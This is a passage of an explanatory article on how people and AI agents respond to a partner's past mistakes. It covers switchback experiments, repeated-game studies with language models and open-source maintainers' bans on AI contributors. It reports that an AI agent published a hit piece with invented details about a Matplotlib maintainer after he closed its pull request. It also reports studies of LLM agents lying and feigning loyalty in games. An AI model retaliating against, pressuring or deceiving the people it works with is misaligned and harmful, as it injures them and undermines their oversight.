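| 5.0 | −2.8% |

The effect built up over time, so a short test would have missed much of it. About 18% of the decline in listening came from people listening for fewer hours on the days they listened, and 41% came from people listening on fewer days. The remaining 41% came from people who did not use Pandora in the final month, so they would not have noticed if it had played fewer adverts then.

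*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) compared showing an advert after every six items in the news feed with showing one after every three or every nine. More adverts reduced use of the feed, but in Gwern.net's reading, the short-term effect accounted for most of the change over three months. The difference between short-term and long-term effects therefore has to be measured separately for each service.

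### Experiments on a single counterpart

Google could compare users with different histories because it had many users who reacted independently of one another. A ride-hailing company can't easily do this within one city, because all its passengers draw on the same drivers. An agent with one supplier can't do it at all. The company or agent can instead run a switchback experiment, which switches between treatments over time and compares the periods.

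The main difficulty is carryover, the influence of an earlier treatment on later outcomes. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) use "the order of the carryover" to mean how long a treatment continues to affect outcomes, written here as m periods. This order plays the same role as the memory of a memory-bounded counterpart.

Suppose a delivery platform tests a higher fee in one city. Each day with the higher fee raises that day's earnings by 10 points but annoys customers, which lowers earnings by 4 points on each of the next three days. A permanently higher fee would therefore lower earnings by 2 points per day (10 − 3 × 4 = −2). The platform sets the fee by tossing a coin every morning. To allow for carryover of order m, its analysts use only days when the fee was the same as on each of the previous m days.

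| Carryover assumed, m | Estimated effect of the higher fee | Share of days the analysts can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | +10 | 100% |
| 1 day | +6 | 50% |
| 2 days | +2 | 25% |
| 3 days (correct) | −2 | 12.5% |

If m is too low, the platform will raise its fee and lose money. Collecting more data won't help, because the estimate will converge on the wrong number. Setting m too high is safer but wastes data. With m = 4, the estimate would still be −2, but the analysts could use only one day in 16.

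Tossing the coin less often makes more days usable. At m = 3, half of all days qualify if the platform leaves each fee in place for three days, and three quarters qualify if it leaves each fee in place for six. But 120 days then contain only 40 or 20 coin tosses, so a few unusual weeks can distort the result. Bojinov and colleagues work out when to toss the coin to make the estimate as precise as possible in the worst case. They also analyse what happens when m is wrong and give a procedure for identifying m from the data.

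Longer blocks alone are not enough. With seven-day blocks and no allowance for carryover, the estimate in the example is still +1.4, because the first three days of each block reflect the previous fee. Mini-batches have the same problem when the counterpart has bounded memory.

*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) extends the method to several units, such as cities, each with its own coin tosses. It excludes fixed cycles, such as changing the fee every day. A platform that did this would never charge the same fee two days in a row, so it couldn't separate the effect of today's fee from the effect of yesterday's.

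Gwern.net ran its own experiment in 2017, which was effectively a switchback. It turned banner adverts on and off in random two-day blocks for 288 days, because readers share links with one another and the aim was to measure the effect on total traffic. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* estimates that showing adverts to every visitor would reduce traffic by 14%. If readers put off by the adverts stayed away for weeks, some of that loss fell on days without adverts, and the true figure is higher.

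The method fails against a counterpart that never forgives. Suppose an agent uses a switchback to compare cooperating and defecting against grim trigger. Once the agent has defected, defecting always earns a point more than cooperating. The result will therefore favour defection, whatever finite m the analyst chooses, although steady cooperation would have earned more. With many such counterparts, the agent could get the right answer by cooperating with some and defecting against others from the start, but it would permanently lose the cooperation of those it defected against.

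### Retraining on a population that reacts slowly

After an experiment, companies usually keep retraining their models on new data, which reflect how people reacted to earlier models. Researchers call this performative prediction. Most early work assumed that people react only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets each round's data depend on both the previous data and the current model, so that people can adapt gradually. The paper extends earlier results about when retraining settles so that they cover this case.

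A music service can illustrate the condition. Let q be the share of listening that goes to new releases. Each month the service measures q and recommends that share of new releases. If it recommended a share x forever, listening would settle at 0.2 + 0.5x, and each month it moves a tenth of the way there. Retraining then gives

next q = 0.9q + 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.5q) = 0.95q + 0.02.

Listening settles at 40%. If it starts at 80%, half the distance is gone after about 14 months.

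In general, let r be the strength of the reaction (0.5 here) and s its speed (0.1 here). Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − s(1 − r). Retraining settles if this factor is between −1 and 1.

| Strength of reaction, r | Everyone reacts at once, s = 1 | Gradual reaction, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5: settles | 0.95: settles slowly |
| 1.2 | 1.2: drifts away | 1.02: drifts away slowly |
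| −1.5 | −1.5: swings ever more widely | 0.75: settles |

In the last row, people overreact by turning away from whatever the service promotes. It helps here if people react slowly, because the service retrains before they have turned too far away.

A site that repeatedly retrains can settle on a poor choice. Suppose that it shows x adverts per page, and that clicks per advert equal users' attention times (1 − x/2). If the site treats attention as fixed, it will choose x = 1, which maximises clicks at any given level of attention. But attention gradually moves to 1 − x/2, so the site ends up with 0.25 clicks per page, and further retraining will not change its choice. At x = 2/3 it would eventually get 0.296, or about 19% more clicks with a third fewer adverts.

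The two standards correspond closely to external and policy regret. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on all past models, and counts a sequence of models as stable if no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arose. The site with one advert per page meets this standard, as would an agent that always defects against grim trigger. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj instead define the best strategy as the single model with the lowest long-term loss if the company keeps using it. The site does not meet this second standard.

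### How users react to an AI's mistakes

Recent experiments measure similar reactions to AI systems. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI tool would succeed in generating diagrams, saw it make one, three or five errors, and then bid to use it. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Four additional errors therefore lowered the average bid by about 22%, a gradual decline unlike grim trigger. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was small and not statistically significant ($0.23 against $0.25). Because participants bid only once, the experiment didn't measure how long the lower valuation lasts.

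The kind of error may matter more than its difficulty. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, classified users' responses to different errors. After the chatbot invented information, 17.5% of responses expressed a loss of trust and 15.5% an intention to use AI differently, compared with 9.2% and 8.7% after ordinary factual errors. But another 20.1% of the responses to invented information made trust conditional on the AI's future performance, and the same share accepted that AI can make mistakes. These are stated attitudes, and people often don't change their habits after saying they will.

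Users can react only to errors they know about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people repeatedly consulted an AI adviser. Participants who learned the correct answers adjusted how much they relied on it. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time remained as persuasive as one that had always been right. A company that tests an AI bookkeeper for three months may therefore see no loss of trust, because its clients won't discover the errors until the annual audit.

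## How people and language models treat a partner's past conduct

Google's experiments measured the average reaction of a large population. Laboratory games can show how one player responds to a particular act, because researchers see every move on both sides. Economists have run such games with people for decades, and computer scientists now run them with language models. The results give some idea of how often an agent will meet a counterpart that behaves like grim trigger.

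### People make allowances for accidents

Subjects usually play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers with anonymous partners. After every round the game continues with a known probability, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The researchers then estimate which mix of strategies, from a list they chose, best explains the moves. In 2011 the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette used a list of six strategies and found that always defecting and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the play, with grim trigger and the three others making up the rest.

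In those games every defection was deliberate. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied games in which a defection could be an accident. In the experiment, 384 people at Harvard played games that lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session. In most sessions the computer reversed each move with a probability of 1/8 or 1/16. Players were told when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

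The table covers sessions in which cooperation was worth 8 points to the partner. The shares of players are rough estimates because they come from groups of 48 to 90 people.

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated straight after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation straight after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| *Estimated share of players:* | | | |
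| Always defect | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Always cooperate | 24% | 0% | 6% |
| Tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat that waits for two or three defections in a row | 0% | 74% | 41% |
| Grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Grim trigger that waits for two or three bad rounds in a row | 16% | 9% | 16% |
| Other | 24% | 5% | 3% |

Without errors, about 31% of players punished permanently. This figure is uncertain, because some of the 24% who seem to cooperate unconditionally may be grim-trigger players who had no occasion to punish because their partners never defected.

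Once accidents were possible, the strict form of grim trigger almost disappeared. It is a poor choice in those conditions because a single accident ends cooperation. If two grim-trigger players both try to cooperate for eight rounds and each move has a 1/8 chance of going wrong, the chance that they avoid a breakdown is (7/8)¹⁶, or about 12%. If each instead waits to retaliate until the other has defected twice in a row, the chance is about 82%.

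Many players overlooked one bad round but stopped cooperating for good after two or three. At an error rate of 1/8, they made up an estimated 16% of players when cooperation gave the partner 8 points, 26% when it gave 5 and 46% when it gave 4. The share was 12% when it gave 3, a benefit too small to make cooperation an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that these shares may be too high. Their list of strategies included none in which a player punishes for three or more rounds and then cooperates again, so the estimates may count such players as permanent punishers. The two are hard to tell apart in games of about eight rounds.

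Subjects often said in a questionnaire that they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. They seem to have done so more out of calculation than kindness. The researchers also asked subjects to divide money with a stranger, and concluded that when cooperation pays well, generosity does not explain who cooperates or how. Patient strategies were also among the most successful. FORRT's replication database has an entry for the study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, which lists one attempt to repeat it, and that attempt succeeded.

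An agent's first mistake is therefore unlikely to end a relationship with a person who knows that accidents happen. But this tolerance depends on the mistake looking like an accident. In the noise-free experiments that Fudenberg and colleagues use for comparison, players knew that every defection was deliberate, and only 13–42% of them cooperated in the round after a partner's first defection.

A group can also be less forgiving than its members. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni in which people played in groups of four and were paired with a random member of their group each round. Each group as a whole behaved much as if everyone in it were playing grim trigger, although few people were.

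### An early algorithm that played with people

Before language models, a learning program that had to cooperate with people needed to learn within a few rounds and could not tell its partner what it was trying to do. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) addressed both problems in *Cooperating with Machines* with an algorithm called S#. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across many kinds of two-player game. The best of these, S++, did well with other programs but did not reliably establish cooperation with people, and people were no better at establishing it with one another.

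S++ chooses among a small set of ready-made strategies rather than learning a move for every situation. It follows each chosen strategy for several rounds and keeps an estimate of the payoff it can realistically achieve. S# adds short messages, chosen from a fixed list, that announce its current strategy's planned moves. It also considers the partner's proposals when choosing a strategy.

In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or the program S#. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both. Pairs of S# cooperated even more, and Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people defected after cooperation was established, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and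 many broke promises. The researchers estimate that without these habits, pairs of people would have cooperated about as much as pairs of S#.

Programs of this family can use a limited form of punishment. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) describes a version in which the program retaliates only against deviations that do it substantial harm, and stops once the offender is slightly worse off than if it had not deviated. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout these sections, a single defection against a cooperator gains 2 points, and each round of mutual defection then gives the offender 2 points less than mutual cooperation would. One round of punishment therefore cancels the gain, and a second makes the offence unprofitable, so a third is unnecessary. Grim trigger would continue the punishment for the rest of the game, and the punisher would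 also lose 2 points each round.

### Do language models forgive?

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) reports the best-known early result on how language models treat a partner's past conduct. GPT-4 played a partner that defected once and cooperated in every later round, and after the defection GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

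This looks like grim trigger, but the test cannot distinguish a grudge from opportunism. Suppose the partner defects in the first of ten rounds and then cooperates whatever happens. With the payoffs used earlier, a player that forgives earns 3 in each of the last nine rounds, or 27 in total, while one that keeps defecting earns 45. Akata and colleagues note that defecting can be optimal against a player known to cooperate unconditionally, especially when the number of rounds is known. Showing that a model holds a grudge even when this lowers its own score would require a partner that rewards forgiveness, as tit-for-tat does.

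Other models behaved differently even at the time. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and found all three more inclined to cooperate than people are. When the conditions discouraged cooperation, most people defected throughout, while the models cooperated at first and then mostly defected, a pattern the researchers also compare to grim trigger. But the models' opponents kept defecting at random, and a forgiving player might respond the same way.

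Later tests found more flexible behaviour. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. The models matched and sometimes beat the best strategies. They were generally not the first to defect, retaliated when provoked, and were generous afterwards. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, they responded within a few rounds. A model that never forgives could not do this if the opponent became more cooperative.

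*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models against 13 fixed strategies, including grim trigger and one that punishes for longer after each new defection, and reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. A company that replaces the model behind its purchasing agent may therefore change how that agent treats a supplier's old mistakes.

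### A partner's record with other people

The *CoopEval* benchmark allows a direct comparison of two uses of memory. In its repetition condition, two or more models keep playing the same partners and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. In its reputation condition, they meet new partners in every round and see how those partners behaved towards others. After each round, the game has an 80% chance of continuing, and every model is prompted to maximise its own points.

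The experiment covered the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The score is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| What the players can see | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the game is played once | 0.07 |
| What the same partners did in earlier rounds | 0.59 |
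| What a new partner did to others | 0.32 |
| The same, plus how those others had behaved | 0.23 |

Language models cooperated much more with partners they knew personally than with partners they had only read about. People did the opposite in the experiment that *CoopEval* cites as the closest comparison, giving somewhat more when help passed between strangers than when it returned to the giver. The models also cooperated less when they saw a more detailed record. In theory, more detail should help, because only the longer record shows whether a player who defected last round was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector.

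In the reputation condition, the models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

Partners' records may not explain this difference. Everyone joins the game at the same time, so players without a record exist only in the first round. A model that grows more cautious over time, whatever its partners' records, would produce the same difference. Introducing newcomers in later rounds would test this. Even so, the result should concern anyone who expects a clean record to earn an agent better treatment. The models' written reasoning adds to that concern. Some of it mentions returning a favour in the repeated game, but none does in the reputation game, where 58% mentions uncertainty about what the other player will do.

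Selection between models can strengthen cooperation. When researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most, the score in the repeated game rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Models that defect too readily do badly once the others have learned what to expect, and they disappear from the population. The researchers could not do this calculation for the reputation games, so it is unknown whether cooperation would recover there.

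The experiment provides less evidence about permanent punishment. After three rounds, the original offence is no longer in the record, so a model can keep punishing only if something else in the last three rounds gives it a reason. There often is such a reason. If both players have been defecting since the offence, the record looks as bad in round 20 as in round two. An offender that returns to cooperating can clear its record in three rounds, whereas a customer with a full archive of emails would still have a record of the offence.

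### Customers who keep going back

Memory barely improved conduct in the trading experiment in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). Four sellers and four consumers, all played by GPT-5.1, traded in a market that resembles car repair. Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6.

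In the basic version, sellers may choose either treatment and charge for either. The market ran for 16 rounds, and in half of the setups consumers could recognise the sellers they had visited before. Consumers saw their own payoffs, so one who paid and received nothing could be certain that the seller had used the cheap treatment on a big problem.

Consumers nevertheless chose mainly by price. Sellers kept cheating at a stable rate through all 16 rounds, and letting consumers recognise sellers had small, mixed effects. It often reduced undertreatment and overcharging slightly while increasing unnecessary treatment.

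The prices explain part of this. A seller who charges 3 for everything and always uses the cheap treatment earns 1 per customer. The consumer gains 7 half the time and loses 3 half the time, an average gain of 2. That is still better than staying away, so a consumer who knows about the cheating has no reason to leave unless another seller is better. An honest seller cannot match the price, because they would lose 3 whenever they treated a big problem.

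Consumers would do better with an honest seller who charges 5 for everything. Their average gain would be 5 instead of 2, and the seller would still earn 1. But this seller could save 4 by undertreating one big problem, which is as much as it earns from four honest rounds. The threat of losing the customer might deter it early on, but not near the end. Since everyone knows that round 16 is the last, the argument that undermined the chain store's threats applies here too. Erlei and Meub's theory predicts that self-interested players will ignore reputation in this version of the game.

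The language models in the experiment did not solve a problem that perfectly selfish players could not solve either, so the result does not prove that models are unable to discipline a cheat. People sometimes do better in such markets than the theory predicts, and the comparison with earlier human data suggests that recognising sellers helped people more reliably than it helped the models. The models bought more often, paid less and concentrated their business on fewer sellers.

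The sellers' instructions did change their behaviour. When the prompt told them to care about the total benefit to everyone, or to dislike unequal outcomes, they rarely cheated for their own gain, though sellers told to dislike inequality provided more unnecessary treatment. A firm dealing with such agents would predict their behaviour better from their instructions than by assuming that their other customers keep them honest.

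### Better outcomes without more honesty

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of whether their neighbours kept their word. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini built up industry and military forces, attacked one another and drew on a shared stock of natural resources. If the stock ran out, everyone lost. Before each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack, or that it would attack nobody.

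The record seemed to help the group. The share of games in which the stock ran out fell from 13% without the record to zero with it. Agents that had not been told they could lie preserved 54% of the stock with the record and 40% without it. Agents that had been told they could lie preserved 61% with the record and 46% without it.

The record barely changed the share of announcements that were false, though, or the number of attacks. About 44% of announcements were false when the prompt said nothing about lying, and about 65% when it allowed lying. The record did reduce one kind of lie, in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, but these betrayals made up no more than about 2% of announcements in any condition. Most lies were empty threats, or threats against one neighbour followed by an attack on another.

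Agents may have feared retaliation for the most serious betrayals but felt free to tell other lies. Bhandary and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why these betrayals were rare, but they do not test it. It is also unclear how a record could have saved the shared stock when it changed neither the rate of lying nor the number of attacks. The result may be due to chance. The analysis covers about 18,700 announcements, but a single game can supply up to 780 of them, so the sample may contain only a few dozen games. A fall from 13% to zero could then reflect a handful of games that went badly.

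### Whom agents choose to work with

Counterparts can also respond to past conduct by working with someone else. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, examined this with Avalon, a game in which players choose teams for missions while some secretly try to make the missions fail. Five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games in a row under fixed names. After each game they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in later games.

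Ellawela counted the favourable words in these notes after 20 games. Over the next 30 games, the two most praised players joined teams 150 times, 46% more often than the two least praised, who joined 103 times. The difference was still 38% without the cases in which players chose themselves.

The players in this experiment could not earn a reputation for loyalty, however, because the computer assigned roles at random before each game. In their notes, other players called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was on the good side and never after games on the evil side. Bob's loyalty in one game did not predict Bob's loyalty in the next, so avoiding Bob for past disloyalty would be a mistake. The agents sometimes noticed this, as when Bob warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap."

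Memory may not have caused the difference. The comparison involves two pairs of players in a single series, and the models might have favoured Alice even without notes, because her name comes first in the list. In a separate, more informative comparison, the evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it. Memory may have helped the good players a little, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

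Good conduct early in a game was poor evidence of loyalty too. Evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games when the models had more time to reason, compared with 27 of 76 comparable games when they reasoned little. An agent that can plan ahead can more easily fool a counterpart that judges it by a short run of good behaviour.

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, studied memory of a partner's usefulness in a setting where that usefulness persisted. Six agents each had one passage of text and answered questions. The same two agents always held the passages with the evidence, and the others held irrelevant ones. No agent knew which was which. In each of three rounds, every agent read one other agent's answer and could revise its own.

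A statistical program, separate from the language models, decided whose answer each agent would read. It tracked how much each pairing had improved the reader's answers, using the correct answers as feedback. After 40 questions, the researchers either kept these statistics for the next 40 or erased them. They repeated the procedure 12 times for each model.

| Effect of keeping the statistics | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
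|---|---|---|
| Reading another agent that held evidence, as a share of all choices | +4.9 points | +4.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.8 to +9.0 | +1.8 to +6.4 |
| Final score, by word overlap with the correct answer | −1.3 points | +0.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −3.2 to +0.6 | −0.6 to +1.0 |

The agents consulted better-informed partners without giving detectably better answers, though a small benefit or a small loss remains possible. To benefit from a good partner, an agent must also recognise a better answer and adopt it. The advantage of old experience can also fade as the program that starts without any catches up. With Gemma, the gap in how often agents chose an evidence holder, including themselves, shrank from 9.6 points in the first half of the second block to 2.2 in the second half.

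An old record should do harm if the partners change. Chu and colleagues tested this with a third model, Qwen3.5-9B, by giving the evidence to agents that had previously held irrelevant passages. Keeping the old statistics lowered the score by 1.4 points more than when the roles stayed the same, but the confidence interval for this difference runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 0.7. Both effects might be weaker outside the laboratory, since few counterparts can use an answer key to judge how useful a partner was after every exchange.

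### What the prompt lets a model remember

People carry their own memory of an offence, but in most of these experiments a language model has only the information about it that researchers put in the prompt. Small differences in the prompt can change how the model behaves.

One such difference is how the amount of history affects cooperation. In *CoopEval*'s reputation games, showing fewer past rounds led to more cooperation. So did lowering the probability that the game would continue, although theory predicts the opposite. Neither change had much effect in repeated games with the same partner. *The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise reports that longer recall erodes language models' intention to cooperate. A model may give too much weight to a few defections in a long list of past moves, or it may handle long lists badly. A summary that puts old defections in proportion could address the first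 problem, and a model that reads long records more reliably could address the second.

The form of the record also matters. Avalon players read their own opinions of one another, players in the sustainability game read a summary of kept and broken promises, and consumers in the market read a list of prices and payoffs. None of these experiments gave the same model the same history in two forms, so they cannot show how much of the difference in behaviour is due to form. Three of the studies also used models from a single company, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the situation from how that company's models tend to behave.

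Prompts also specify what kind of player a model should be. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), which compares open models with people over 100 rounds, calls the two moves "blue" and "yellow" to keep the models from recognising the game. Like *CoopEval*, it instructs the models to maximise their points. But its prompt also describes each model as a human decision-maker with a limited ability to work out the best strategy, and a model that forgives in this role might not forgive otherwise.

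Past experience is a less reliable guide for an agent dealing with other companies' software than for one dealing with people, because a developer can change how much of the past the software sees. A supplier's purchasing program may overlook a late delivery today because its prompt lists only the last three orders. If a developer extends the list to 30, the program may treat the agent worse for something that happened a year ago, even though the agent has done nothing new.

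## Open-source maintainers and AI contributors

Open-source software projects show how people treat AI agents when they have to live with the results, unlike participants in a laboratory game, who part after an hour or so and rarely meet again. Anyone can read and reuse an open-source project's code, and on GitHub, which hosts many such projects, anyone can usually propose a change by opening a pull request. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, review the proposal and decide whether to accept it. In 2026, some maintainers began to permanently ban people who used AI carelessly, publish their names, or refuse all contributions from AI agents.

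### A rejected change to matplotlib

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. By February 2026, its maintainers required a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood it. Their guidelines, which Golin (2026) quoted in full later that month, also forbade people to post AI-generated content through bots or agents and warned that the project might ban those who did.

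On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, opened a Matplotlib pull request that replaced one function with a faster equivalent where this was safe. The benchmarks preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* show reductions in run time of 24% and 36%, or 7 to 9 microseconds per call. Willison (2026) noted that the task had the label "Good first issue". Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* explains that these easy, well-documented tasks exist to bring in newcomers who may stay with the project. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the pull request.

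The next day the account linked to an article of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the article also used personal information from the internet and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh replied that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but held off. Later that day the agent apologised. In a post preserved on Longterm Wiki, it acknowledged that maintainers set limits for good reasons, including the work of reviewing and the need for trust. The original article stayed online after the apology.

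By then, the agent's record was affecting how other projects treated it. Longterm Wiki reports that people in those projects attached warnings to its pull requests, and that a maintainer of the chemistry package PySCF suggested blocking the account.

Six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and said that most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. Their only response to the complaints had been "you should act more professional". They denied ordering the attack or reading the article in advance. But the statement, as reproduced on The Shamblog, also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which may be a slip for "did not". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an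 instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone.

The evidence for different parts of the story varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The account proposed the change, published the article and apologised | The posts themselves |
| The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours in | GitHub data that Shambaugh analysed |
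| The operator neither ordered the article nor read it first | The operator's anonymous statement |
| The agent wrote the article without direction | Shambaugh's estimate: 75% |
| The operator directed or approved the article | Shambaugh's estimate: 20% |
| There was no agent, only a person posing as one | Shambaugh's estimate: 5% |

The activity data Shambaugh published on The Shamblog make it likely that software ran the account. They cannot show whose idea the article was, because the operator could have sent instructions at any time during those 59 hours. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* objected at the time that nobody could tell from public information whether the agent had acted on its own. The operator has since given more detail in a statement, but nobody can verify it. Matplotlib's rule would have excluded the contribution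 either way.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent and asked GitHub to keep the account so that the public record would survive. Agents can also leave work behind for others. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a German programming wiki where OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits in 2026. The pages and the moderators' burden remained after the agents' tasks ended.

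### Ghostty's permanent bans

Mitchell Hashimoto, founder of the terminal emulator Ghostty, changed the project's rules on 22 January 2026 in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026). Outsiders could now use AI only for tasks that the maintainers had already accepted. The maintainers would immediately close any other pull request with AI-generated content. They would permanently ban anyone from contributing after a single submission of bad AI-generated work.

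Early wording of Ghostty's policy, quoted in 1984commitlog's *the driver not the car*, threatened that offenders would be "banned and ridiculed in public". A later version, the *AI Usage Policy*, replaced the ridicule with a public list of denounced users, which other projects may consult. The rules do not apply to Ghostty's own maintainers, who use AI daily. Hashimoto called the policy "an anti-idiot stance" and blamed careless people rather than their tools.

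This is close to grim trigger, and much harsher than the strategies most players used in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiments when accidents were possible. But those players had one partner for about eight rounds, so forgiving a mistake could restore a profitable relationship. A maintainer deals with many strangers, many of whom never return. Forgiving them requires another review and may not benefit the maintainer.

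### How Vouch works

In early February Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool with which any project can keep a list of people it trusts. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* and the tool's documentation, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), describe the procedure:

1. A newcomer introduces themselves in a public post and explains how they would like to contribute.
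2. A member of the project with sufficient rights replies "vouch", and the software adds the newcomer's username to the list. Newcomers who have joined the list this way cannot vouch for others.
3. Whenever someone opens a pull request, an automatic check looks up their username.
4. If a contributor behaves badly, a member can reply "denounce" and add a reason. The software then marks the username with a minus sign.

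The list is a plain text file stored with the project's code, with one username per line. Entries don't expire, so a denounced contributor stays on the list until a member removes the name.

Each project chooses how to treat people who are not on the list:

| Contributor | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| vouched for | may open pull requests | may open pull requests |
| unknown | software closes the pull request | may open pull requests |
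| denounced | software closes the pull request | software closes the pull request |

The lenient setting restricts only known offenders, who can avoid the restrictions by returning under a new username. The strict setting prevents this by applying the same restrictions to every stranger until a member vouches for them. Hashimoto wants joining to be easy, and most people can easily write a short introduction. A language model can too, so the strict setting is better at filtering out people who won't make any effort than at filtering out agents.

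A project can also configure Vouch to read other projects' lists. When Hashimoto announced the tool as mitchellh, he hoped that vouching for or denouncing someone in one project would have "ripple effects" in others. Within weeks, rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* described a program that collects all such lists on GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects approve contributors automatically based on this score. The lists can confine punishment to the offender, as the labels do in Kandori's theory of punishment by strangers, but they lack his rule that restores good standing after a set time. Maintainers who rely on another project's list may also enforce a denunciation without having seen the offence.

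### Adoption and imitation

Vouch attracted attention quickly. By 16 February 2026, 3,024 GitHub users had bookmarked it with a star and 45 had made their own copy. Stars measure interest more than use, and the documentation then called the tool experimental and named only Ghostty as a user. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) uses five projects to illustrate new limits on outside code, and Ghostty is the only one with a vouching rule. The five come from a review of 209 projects' AI policies, but they were chosen to show a pattern, so they don't measure how common vouching is.

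Other projects have copied the rules. The search engine SearXNG's *AI Policy* repeats Ghostty's sentence that "bad AI drivers will be denounced" and blocks offenders from all future contributions. GregTech, a Minecraft mod, uses similar text in its *AI Policy* but says only that offenders "may be blocked". Golin called a vote on adopting matplotlib's rule almost word for word in NuttX, an operating system for small devices. One participant objected that the ban on automated posting was too strict, because non-native English speakers might reasonably have an agent write and submit the description of their work. Golin accepted using AI for help with English but not for automatic submission.

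An agent can therefore face restrictions in a project it has never dealt with, because of what other agents did elsewhere. Some projects go further and exclude human strangers too. Robles and German cite OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which accepts outside code only by invitation, and the web browser Ladybird, which no longer accepts public pull requests. In 2026 GitHub let all projects switch off pull requests or limit them to existing collaborators, citing the rise in AI-assisted contributions as one reason.

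### Why maintainers lost patience

Maintainers' main complaint is that AI has made contributions easy to produce but not to check. Hashimoto writes that the effort of making a change used to hold back careless people, and that bad contributions have since increased tenfold or more. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. By then, maintainers had to read 20 to 30 reports to find a valid one, up from about six.

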